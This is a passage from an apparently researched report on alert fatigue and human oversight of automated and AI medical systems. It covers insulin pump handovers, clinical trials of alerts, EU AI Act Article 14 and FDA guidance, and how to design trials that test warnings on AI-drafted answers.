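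In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial of Medtronic's newer technology, participants spent more than 94% of their time in automatic mode. They left it an average of 1.2 times a week:

| Reason for leaving automatic mode | Exits per person per week |
|---|---|
| User switched it off | 0.3 |
| Missing calibration, after a period of "Safe Basal" | 0.3 |
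| Expired sensor, after a period of "Safe Basal" | 0.2 |
| All reasons, including others | 1.2 |

"Safe Basal", a simple form of graceful handover, is a temporary mode in which the pump keeps giving background insulin while the user fixes the problem. About a quarter of exits from automated mode happened at night, or roughly one per person every three weeks. Sensor expiry times are predictable, so a reminder before bedtime could prevent some of these night-time exits.

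The 94% isn't directly comparable with the Australian 63%, because people in a trial get more support and may be more motivated than those in ordinary clinics. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* found that a free, open-source system was adjusting insulin at least 83% of the time for the typical user who kept sending data for six months. Connection and communication problems made up 27% of the issues people reported.

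A lost connection can be dangerous. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* describes two adults who had severe low blood sugar when an early system was not working. In both cases, the system had stopped insulin because it predicted a low, then lost its wireless connection to the pump an hour before the episode. Exercise probably contributed in one case, and in the other the person had probably given too much insulin while changing equipment. Both recovered fully.

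Falling back to the patient's usual insulin rate would be hazardous in this situation because it would restart insulin that the system was deliberately withholding. A sound alone might not help, because both adults had a history of not noticing the symptoms of low blood sugar and the episodes happened during overnight use. The pump needs to retain the reason for the last automatic decision even when it loses contact with the software that made it.

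### Experiments on taking over

The clearest measurements of takeover time come from cars. Sujan and colleagues cite research in which drivers took up to eight seconds to regain full control, depending on the situation and how distracted they were. At motorway speed, a car travels more than 200 metres in that time. They also cite Waymo, the self-driving car company, which argued in 2018 that designers should ultimately remove the human driver because people can't react quickly and reliably enough. A nurse could take even longer than a driver to regain control, because she may not be in the room.

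In a simulator study of 16 Boeing 747 pilots, which Sujan and colleagues also describe, the pilots' manual flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. These problems seemed to depend on how actively the pilots supervised the automation. A nurse taking over an automated infusion may likewise remember how to set the rate but not know which rate the patient needs.

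Similar experiments on clinicians seem to be scarce. The Johns Hopkins team had 20 critical-care nurses manage insulin in 12 simulated scenarios, some by hand and some with software that chose the dose, and measured errors and task time for each method. That comparison shows whether the software helps while it is working, but a takeover experiment would also need the software to fail partway through. It would need to measure the time to a safe dose, because a nurse can silence an alarm in two seconds and take another 20 minutes to understand it.

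### Showing the system's state and margin continuously

If an automated pump gives no sign of trouble until it fails, a nurse has to take over without knowing what led to the failure. A continuous display would let the nurse follow events beforehand. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* sets the minimum requirement that it be very clear whether automatic control is working. A better display would also show how close the system is to its limits.

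The patient's measurements can look normal while that margin shrinks. Suppose an insulin pump has a maximum rate of 10 units an hour. At 8 a.m. it needs 2 units an hour to keep the patient's blood sugar on target, and by noon it needs 9. An alarm based on blood sugar would not have sounded all morning, even though the pump went from 20% to 90% of its maximum rate.

The display can also estimate the time left:

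time left = (limit − current value) ÷ rate of change

For the patient in the earlier example, with a limit of 14, this gives (14 − 11) ÷ 3, or one hour. The estimate assumes that the blood sugar keeps rising at the same rate, so a meal, a new drug or a worsening infection could make it badly wrong. It is still more useful to a nurse planning her next hour than a green light that shows only that automatic mode is on.

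The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* describes a signal partway between a display and an alarm. In its example, a pump choosing between two dosing scales assigns 70% confidence to changing scale and 30% to staying on the current one. It changes scale but shows an "uncertainty marker" to alert the clinician. This is closer to an output warning than to a handover because the pump stays in control. Like any warning based on confidence, it can fail to appear when a wrong choice has high confidence.

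Displays interrupt less than alarms, but they help only if someone looks at them. A nurse with several patients may not see a shrinking margin, so the pump still needs an audible alert when the time left approaches the time she needs to take over. The two work better together, because a nurse who hears the alarm can check the display to find out what is happening.

Clinicians can also stay involved by confirming each change before the system makes it. The 2026 review of blood-pressure systems places this approach between software that only advises and software that acts alone with an emergency override. Confirmation reduces the risk of unnoticed errors, but it can require many prompts. If a system adjusted a dose every five minutes, as the 670G does, a nurse would have to confirm 144 changes per patient in a 12-hour shift.

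## Alert fatigue: how too many alerts defeat the purpose

Clinicians stop responding to alerts for at least three reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. For example, a nurse who has to confirm 144 dose changes for each patient in a shift will soon confirm them without reading them, which most people would call alert fatigue.

### Habituation, distrust and lack of time

People can become habituated to an alert simply because it keeps appearing, even if it is right every time. They may then ignore it or, like the train and car drivers, give the smallest response that makes it go away.

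Clinicians come to distrust alerts that keep turning out to be wrong. A clinician who has checked 20 warnings and found nothing has good reason to doubt the next one. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that people may respond to alerts about as often as the alerts have been right. If 30% of warnings have been right, they would act on about 30%. Since they don't know which warnings are right, they would act on some false ones and ignore some true ones.

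A clinician covering three wards may notice an alert and believe it, but still dismiss it because other patients are waiting.

| Cause | What it predicts | Remedy that fits | Remedy unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Response falls the more often the alert appears, and partly recovers after a gap or a change in its appearance | Fewer repeats; varied timing or appearance | Better accuracy with just as many repeats |
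| Distrust | Response follows the share of alerts that prove right | Retiring or improving inaccurate alerts | New colours or sounds |
| Lack of time | Response falls when staff are busy or several alerts arrive together, and recovers in quiet periods | Fewer, shorter and better-timed alerts; more staff | Making alerts harder to dismiss |

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports all three causes, based on interviews with 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospitals. One doctor said that after an alert had popped up 20 times in a day, nobody paid attention to it, whatever its colour. Another compared repetitive alerts to the boy who cried wolf. Others had more trouble on ward rounds and night shifts, when they were short of time. Twenty interviews can't show which cause is the most common, and all three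 can affect the same alert.

### What override rates show

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, gives override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. Ancker and colleagues quoted the same range from a 2006 article, so it is much older than the review. Still, there is little sign of improvement. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, notes that override rates can exceed 90%. For decision support of all kinds, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, cite a meta-analysis of 60 study arms that found clinician uptake of 34.2%.

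Many alerts deserve to be overridden, so a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are tired or careless. Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts over ten months (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90%, and in most cases they were right to. Overrides were less often justified in an older study of 157,483 alerts, which HealthExec summarises. Clinicians overrode about half of the alerts, and the researchers judged only half of those overrides appropriate, so clinicians wrongly dismissed roughly a quarter of all the alerts.

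Override rates are even harder to interpret for output warnings. If the software flags a correct AI answer, the best response is to look at the answer again and then accept it. But the software may record the same click whether or not the clinician looked again.

### Repeated reminders in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues compared some of the possible causes using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of primary care clinics in and around New York City. The software produced about 1.27 million reminders, for example about vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about one in five. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

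Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already received the reminder about the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

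If the first association is causal, adding a reminder can reduce the total number clinicians accept. Suppose a doctor receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 60 per 100 visits. With a fourth reminder per visit, her acceptance rate would fall to 14%, and she would accept 56.

The link between more reminders and lower acceptance may not be entirely causal. Patients with several illnesses trigger more reminders and also leave less time for each one, and the adjustment for illness may not have removed that effect. Oddly, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders.

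The number of patients or visits per year made no measurable difference. Ancker and colleagues took this as evidence that workload itself has no effect, but yearly totals are a poor measure of time pressure. A part-time doctor may have few visits in a year and still be rushed in all of them. The records did not cover interruptions or how hurried the clinician was.

To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. If habituation were important, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the flu vaccination reminder followed that pattern, and many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. But these clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year, so a new one may have seemed like more of the same. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in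 which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The finding about repeats doesn't distinguish habituation from distrust either. Both would lead clinicians to ignore a repeated reminder, habituation because the reminder is familiar and distrust because it is less likely to contain anything new.

None of these alerts were about an AI system's work. But an output warning would reach the same clinicians on the same screens, so a hospital should count the alerts its clinicians already receive before adding another. The results are most worrying for required-action prompts, which are designed to appear in every case.

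### Nurses' accounts of the BioButton and a sepsis flag

The BioButton is a small sensor that sticks to a patient's chest and continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. UC Davis Health in California introduced it in 2023 in a unit for bone marrow transplant patients. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, said in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that the alerts flagged a change in vital signs without giving specifics, and that she often found nothing when she followed them up.

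Managers had told the nurses that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that the vital signs it measured change late in such a stroke, after signs like slurred speech or difficulty waking. She said nurses were detecting the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over the existing monitors.

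Other wearable monitors have had similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. In some cases, staff deliberately switched alarms off.

False alerts about one patient can also harm others. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente says it tests and monitors its systems rigorously.

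Adam Hart's account shows a different danger, that staff may follow an alert even when the treatment could harm the patient. Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was receiving an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing and extra fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor overheard them and ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

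This is one nurse's account, and the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. If it is accurate, the staff gave the alert too much weight. A hospital that fights alert fatigue by pressing staff to obey alerts could make such cases more common. Newton and colleagues similarly warn that if most AI-based alerts are right, busy clinicians may accept them all automatically.

The BioButton produced patient alarms, and the sepsis flag was an AI output, so neither was an engagement alert. But an output warning could cause the same trouble if it didn't show clinicians which part of an answer to check, or if a protocol required them to reject every answer with a warning.

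### The blocked warfarin orders

Designers can respond to ignored alerts by making them impossible to ignore. Strom and colleagues tested this in a trial published in 2010, and *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes it in more detail. The alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin.

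The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs. In the other group, the computer blocked the second order. To get the antibiotic, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter one specific reason, preventing a type of pneumonia.

In 57% of cases, clinicians who saw the alert did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, where the software only logged the alerts it would have shown, the figure was 13.5%. That is a very large effect for an alert. But the ethics board ended the trial early, after about six months, because treatment had been delayed or omitted for four patients in the alert group:

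- one waited three days for the antibiotic;
- one, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic needed to prevent an infection;
- two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days.

The alerts in this group concerned only 52 patients, so about one in 13 was affected. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine said that nobody was harmed. But the researchers did not count the bleeds that the alert may have prevented, so the trial can't show whether it did more harm than good. Before the trial began, the same ethics board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to deny it to the control group.

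The effect also faded, with clinicians giving the desired response most often in the first three months and steadily less often after that. Perhaps they learned, or heard from colleagues, how to get the order through. Habituation is not an obvious explanation, because the 55 clinicians who triggered the alert saw it only three or four times each on average.

The trial is most relevant to required-action prompts, especially those that block an order. For example, an AI system might propose an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis, but the software won't release the order until the doctor records her own diagnosis. If she is called away first, the patient's treatment is delayed. Blocking prompts therefore need a quick emergency override, and someone has to follow up on abandoned orders.

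### Kidney-injury alerts and deaths at two hospitals

In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested an alert for an abrupt loss of kidney function that has no symptoms of its own and that doctors often miss. The software detected the injury from blood tests and showed a message whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's record. The message linked to suggested tests and did not block any action. If the clinician agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, that clinician did not see the message again for 48 hours.

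The trial randomized 6,030 patients at six American hospitals to alerts or usual care. The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days:

| | With alerts | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome, all hospitals | 21.3% | 20.9% | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| Main outcome, two non-teaching hospitals | 24.3% | 16.3% | 1.49 (1.12 to 1.98) |
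| Deaths, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| Deaths, four teaching hospitals | – | – | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |

The alerts had no overall benefit, and at the two non-teaching hospitals more patients died with them (59) than without them (33). Wilson and colleagues thought chance an unlikely explanation. The control group's death rate of 8.6% was not unusually low, since it matched the rate for such patients at these hospitals two years before the trial. Adjusting for patients' characteristics reduced the relative risk of death to 1.58, but the confidence interval still excluded 1.

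There are also reasons to doubt that the alerts caused the extra deaths. The researchers had planned to compare the hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients died both with and without the alerts, so fewer deaths at the teaching hospitals offset the extra ones elsewhere. The researchers also couldn't explain how the alerts might have caused deaths. Clinicians who saw them ordered more intravenous fluids, but neither that nor the number of other alerts accounted for the deaths. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the alerts may have distracted clinicians from more important care or led them to do something unnecessary. They call the result hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

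Later evidence supports the disappointing overall result. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a 2024 meta-analysis, concluded that such alerts are unlikely to reduce deaths by 10% and linked them to more dialysis. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* found that seven of ten non-randomized studies, which are weaker evidence, had reported better patient outcomes, whereas the randomized trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm.

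Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have had kidney injury, so distrust of false alerts can't easily explain the failure. But the alert gave no patient-specific advice, and it went to a median of seven clinicians per patient. A junior doctor in the Australian interviews said that when an alert goes to the whole team, it becomes everyone's job, and people give it less priority.

In a later trial with more than 5,000 patients, the alerts identified patients taking drugs that could worsen the kidney injury. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) reports that clinicians stopped more of those drugs, without endangering patients, and that one subgroup had better outcomes. A benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence, but the trial suggests that clinicians respond better to an alert they can act on.

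An output warning is much like the first kidney alert. "This answer may be wrong" can be true without helping the doctor decide what to do next, whereas "The draft doesn't address the child's rapid breathing" gives her something to check. The possible increase in deaths is harder to apply to engagement alerts because nobody knows what caused it, but it means hospitals shouldn't assume an extra message is harmless.

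### Why a stricter setting can catch more errors

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 errors, and the hospital can choose a sensitive or a strict setting for the warning software. This example uses assumed response rates.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 45 | 30 |
| False warnings | 285 | 19 |
| Positive predictive value (share of warnings that are right) | 14% | 61% |
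| Share of warnings clinicians act on (assumed) | 40% | 80% |
| Errors caught through warnings | 18 | 24 |
| False warnings clinicians act on | 114 | 15 |

The strict setting misses 15 errors that the sensitive one would have flagged, but clinicians using it catch six more errors overall and investigate about 100 fewer false warnings. A doctor with 20 cases a day would see about one warning a day instead of six or seven.

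Which setting is better depends on how often clinicians act on its warnings. If they act on 80% of warnings at the strict setting, they catch 24 errors, so they catch more at the sensitive setting only if they act on more than 53% of its warnings (24 ÷ 45). If they acted on 80% at both settings, they would catch 36 errors at the sensitive one. If they matched their response rate to the share of warnings that are right, as Ancker and colleagues suggest people may do, they would catch about six errors at the sensitive setting and about 18 at the strict one.

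A short pilot could easily favour the wrong setting. In the first week, clinicians may still investigate most warnings, so the sensitive setting will look better. Its advantage could disappear once they learn how many are false.

A hospital can use different alert settings for different kinds of error. It may prefer a sensitive setting for dangerous errors, such as a missed ketoacidosis, and a stricter one that raises fewer alerts for everything else.

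### Retiring and repairing poor alerts

Retiring poor alerts addresses distrust and also saves time. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital retired irrelevant alerts. But the rate could have fallen without any pharmacist paying more attention. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode. They will now override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. To find out whether attention has improved, a hospital has to compare responses to the alerts it kept, before and after the change.

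Some alerts have a sensible purpose but malfunction, so they need to be repaired rather than retired. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that prompted doctors to check a new patient's home medications. It went off if they opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another alert, about suicide risk, relied on old diagnoses in the patient's problem list instead of the reason for the current admission.

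*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, describes a programme led by nursing informatics staff that reduced interruptions by systematically looking for alerts to retire or redesign. The staff who receive the alerts are well placed to do this because they know which ones never lead to action. The hospital could also review each type of output warning separately, since an overall accuracy figure would hide differences between types. For example, warnings about drug doses may usually be right while warnings about unusual images are usually wrong.

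### Suppressing repeats

Suppressing repeated alerts should help with all three causes, and Ancker and colleagues recommend it, although they did not test it. In their data, once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year, so suppressing those repeats would have removed almost no alerts that clinicians accepted.

When a reminder they had already dismissed appeared again, clinicians dismissed it 87.9% of the time and accepted it about one time in eight. A doctor may dismiss a vaccine reminder during a hurried visit and act on it the next month. A permanent "don't show again" option would remove that second chance, so a temporary pause is safer.

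The system could hide a warning about an AI answer from a clinician who has already reviewed that answer, but it should show the warning again if the answer changes or new test results arrive. Another clinician who relies on the same answer may also need to see the warning.

### Severity grades and quieter displays

Software can reserve pop-ups for serious problems and show the rest as an icon or a line of text. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) proposes changes including grading alerts by risk and sending some alerts to pharmacists. The review cautiously concludes that such changes may reduce alert fatigue.

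Grading alerts by severity is useful only if the highest grade is uncommon. At Penda Health in Kenya, nearly half of visits at first triggered at least one red alert. Clinicians also judge an alert's importance by how easily they can dismiss it. One Australian doctor reasoned that a vital alert wouldn't have a "not now" button. Others thought it reasonable for the software to require a reason when they overrode an important alert, because this made them at least skim it. Like any prompt that requires an action, this will probably stop working if clinicians have to respond to it many times a day.

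Passive alerts save time, but doctors in the Australian interviews overlooked them more often than pop-ups, and one described alerts as "part of the furniture". A small icon may be enough to flag a doubtful phrase in a draft letter, but it would be a poor choice for a missed emergency.

Sending alerts to someone with more time can help a busy clinician. For example, a pharmacist could review warnings about AI-proposed doses. The hospital should make one person responsible for each warning, or it will repeat the problem of the kidney alerts that went to everybody.

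### Limits per shift and varied timing

There is little evidence about where to set a limit on alerts per shift. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. Part of the study relied on the nurses' own reports, and wards with more alerts may also have sicker patients and busier staff, so the study doesn't show that 20 is a safe maximum.

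A fixed daily limit on alerts could also hide the most important one. If the software shows only the first 20 and the 21st is about a missed ketoacidosis, the doctor never sees it. It would be safer to set a threshold that usually keeps the number of alerts manageable, and to exempt serious errors from any limit.

Varying the timing of alerts is a remedy for habituation, and the inquiry into the Beresfield train collision proposed random checks for much the same reason. There seems to be no clinical trial of it, and the experience of the Australian doctor who stopped noticing alerts in any colour gives little reason to expect the effect of novelty to last. Varied timing also doesn't reduce false warnings, and unpredictable interruptions may disrupt a busy clinician's work more than predictable ones.

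Showing alerts at the right moment may be more useful than varying when they appear. The Australian doctors quickly dismissed messages that appeared when they opened a record, because they had opened it to do something else. A warning about an AI-drafted prescription would fit better while the doctor is reading the draft.

Sometimes a hospital has too few staff to respond to its alerts. In *Real-World Data Needs Real-World Doctors*, an opinion piece without new data, Price and Von Raesfeld (2026) argue that AI can now detect problems in minutes, while patients may wait weeks for a clinician to act. Louder alarms don't give clinicians more time, but a short-staffed hospital can reduce the number of alerts or add staff to deal with them.

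## What regulators ask for and how an alert should be tested

No EU or US rule seems to require manufacturers of medical AI to include an engagement alert, or to prove that the alert works if they do. EU law does require them to help users stay aware of automation bias, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats this bias mainly as a reason to regulate some software more closely.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

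The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The current text of its rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to "high-risk" systems. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must supply such a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
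- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The provider can build measures into the system or specify them for the hospital to carry out. The measures should be in proportion to the risk and to how much the system does by itself.

An engagement alert would be one way to meet the second requirement, but because the law mentions only awareness, a provider could plausibly argue that a training session or a page in the manual is enough. The evidence that awareness protects people is mixed at best. General warnings didn't protect the medical students in the prescribing experiment, and training didn't protect the physicians in the first Lahore trial.

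Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. Article 14 doesn't prescribe a checking procedure for medical AI.

Regulators would also find it hard to check whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the usual methods of compliance testing don't easily apply to it. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works by pressing it, but someone has to study a radiologist to find out whether they still question the AI at the end of a shift.

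### When the EU rules apply

A medical AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices. The main exceptions are low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows:

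| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and access to essential services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including most medical AI | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some products may never have to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a manufacturer that lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy an AI system in 2030 that has never had to meet Article 14, and its manufacturer might avoid redesigning the screen to keep the exemption.

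The rules for medical devices may also change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the EU's medical device laws the main framework for these products, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's health committee has since backed removing the overlap between the two, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices, and health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk ones. The full Parliament and EU governments must still agree before any of this becomes law.

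### What FDA says about automation bias and urgent decisions

In the US, the most relevant document is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance on which programs count as medical devices and so come under the agency's oversight. Software for clinicians doesn't count as a device if it meets four criteria. One is that it doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram, so an AI that marks suspicious areas on scans is a device. Another is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

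FDA considers automation bias under that last criterion. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the version issued on 29 January, describes the bias as including errors of both commission and omission. FDA holds that the bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the clinician doesn't have time to consider other information. Software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore doesn't meet the criterion.

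For example, FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood tests, if the program meets the other criteria. If the same program predicted a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it as a device.

FDA states its claim about urgency more firmly than the evidence supports. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, participants abandoned correct judgements after seeing wrong AI estimates equally often with and without a countdown. Regulating urgent uses more closely is still reasonable, because a clinician with no time to check an answer can't be much of a safeguard.

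FDA also recommends that software tell the clinician about missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. This is similar to an output warning about an unusual case, but it concerns the data and not whether the AI's answer is wrong. To avoid overloading clinicians, the software should first show the information that matters most to the decision. FDA says developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to check that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. The guidance is not binding.

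FDA has separate guidance on human factors, which covers whether people can use a device safely. Manufacturers usually test this in simulated sessions, which can show that a nurse understands an alert but not that she will still read it after six months.

Software that meets all four criteria doesn't go through FDA's device review. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health has warned that doctors are poor at spotting errors in AI-drafted replies. He has also complained that no federal structure exists to vet the safety of many widely used AI tools, Healthcare Innovation reports. Hospitals that buy such tools have to find out for themselves whether their clinicians can catch the tools' errors.

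### What to measure

Like the drowsy users of the German train device, clinicians can respond promptly to an alert without checking anything, so a proper test needs several measures:

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the alert | Whether clinicians notice it, and what they do next | They may dismiss it without checking the AI's answer |
| AI errors caught | Whether clinicians find the AI's mistakes | Someone who rejected every answer would catch them all |
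| Correct AI advice rejected | Whether the alert makes clinicians too suspicious | Someone who accepted every answer would score perfectly |
| Time per case | How much work the alert adds | A shorter time may mean less checking |
| Patient outcomes | Whether patients benefit | Serious harm is rare, so small trials will usually miss a difference |

The second and third measures are useful only together. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* describes a commentary in which Christopher Myers and two co-authors make a similar point. Doctors have to avoid both relying on wrong AI advice and ignoring correct advice, often without knowing how the AI reached its answer.

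A hospital's software usually records clicks automatically, so acknowledgement and override rates are the easiest figures to collect. They prove little by themselves. Suppose four clinicians each review 1,000 AI answers, 10 of which are wrong, and acknowledge every alert they see:

| Clinician | Alerts acknowledged | AI answers overridden | AI errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
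| A | 100% | 1% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 |
| B | 100% | 1% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 990 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 |
| D | 100% | 3% | 8 of 10 | 22 of 990 |

A and B look identical in the click records, but A is perfect and B does worse than C, who approves everything. D makes more mistakes than C (24 against 10), but she may still be the safer doctor if the eight errors she catches are dangerous and the 22 good answers she rejects lead only to a few extra blood tests. A hospital therefore has to count the mistakes and record how serious each one is.

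A low override rate for the alerts themselves is just as ambiguous. Clinicians may rarely override alerts because the alerts are good, or because a protocol requires them to follow even false ones.

Patient outcomes matter most but are the hardest to measure, since even a trial as large as Penda's could easily miss a worthwhile benefit. Smaller trials should still monitor deaths and serious complications, because nobody could have detected the extra deaths at two hospitals in the kidney-injury trial from response rates and time per case.

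### A trial that runs for months

Suppose a group of clinics wants to test an output warning on AI-drafted replies to patients. It could show the warnings to a randomly chosen half of its doctors. The other half would use the same AI, but the software would log their warnings without showing them, as it did at Penda.

Randomizing patients instead of doctors would probably make the warnings look less effective than they are, because a doctor who learns from warnings about some patients would become more careful with the others. Doctors in the same clinic may also pass on what they learn. If they work closely together, it is better to randomize whole clinics, although the trial will then need more doctors.

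In a test of an alert, the AI should be wrong about as often as it is in routine use, not in half of the cases as in the Lahore trials. At a realistic rate, there will be few natural errors to study, and experts would have to review every case to find them all. Researchers could therefore plant errors and intercept them before they reach patients.

The choice of planted errors affects a trial's result. According to AHRQ, people who have seen a plausible diagnosis are less likely to think of an uncommon one, and they examine an answer less closely if it confirms what they already suspected. A trial that planted only misspelled drug names would test neither tendency, so some of the planted errors should be plausible and fit the doctor's likely first impression.

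The trial has to run for months because people adapt to alerts, as the Tesla drivers did. After six months, researchers could compare the first month with the last, then turn off the warnings for a few weeks while still intercepting the planted errors. If doctors who had received warnings then caught fewer errors than the control group, they had probably come to depend on the warnings.

Researchers should register the main outcomes and the number of participants before the study starts. The experts who judge whether a doctor was right to reject an answer shouldn't know which study group the doctor was in. Switching to a better AI model partway through the study would change the share of warnings that are false, so researchers should either keep the same version throughout or analyse each version separately.

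### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose the researchers expect doctors to catch about 80% of planted errors and want to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula is:

number of planted errors = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected detection rate (0.8) and d is the margin of error (0.1). The required sample is 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.01, or about 62 planted errors. At one planted error per hundred cases, the test needs 6,200 cases. A doctor who handles 20 cases a day would need 310 working days to handle them all alone.

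Researchers could get 62 errors from only 1,240 cases by planting an error in one of every 20, but the prevalence effect would probably make the detection rate higher than in ordinary work.

The formula also assumes that the 62 results are independent, and they aren't, because some doctors are consistently better at catching errors than others. To correct for this, researchers multiply the number of errors by:

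1 + (m − 1) × r

In this formula, m is the number of planted errors each doctor sees, and r measures how alike one doctor's results are. r is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different doctors, and 1 if each doctor catches either everything or nothing. If m is 6 and r is 0.1 (an illustrative figure), the total rises by half, to 93 planted errors, which requires 9,300 cases and about 16 doctors.

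More cases can't make up for too few doctors. With r at 0.1, the results from five doctors would never give more information than 50 independent results (5 ÷ 0.1), even if each doctor reviewed a million cases. Many of the experiments on AI advice had few participants, so they are weak evidence about clinicians in general.

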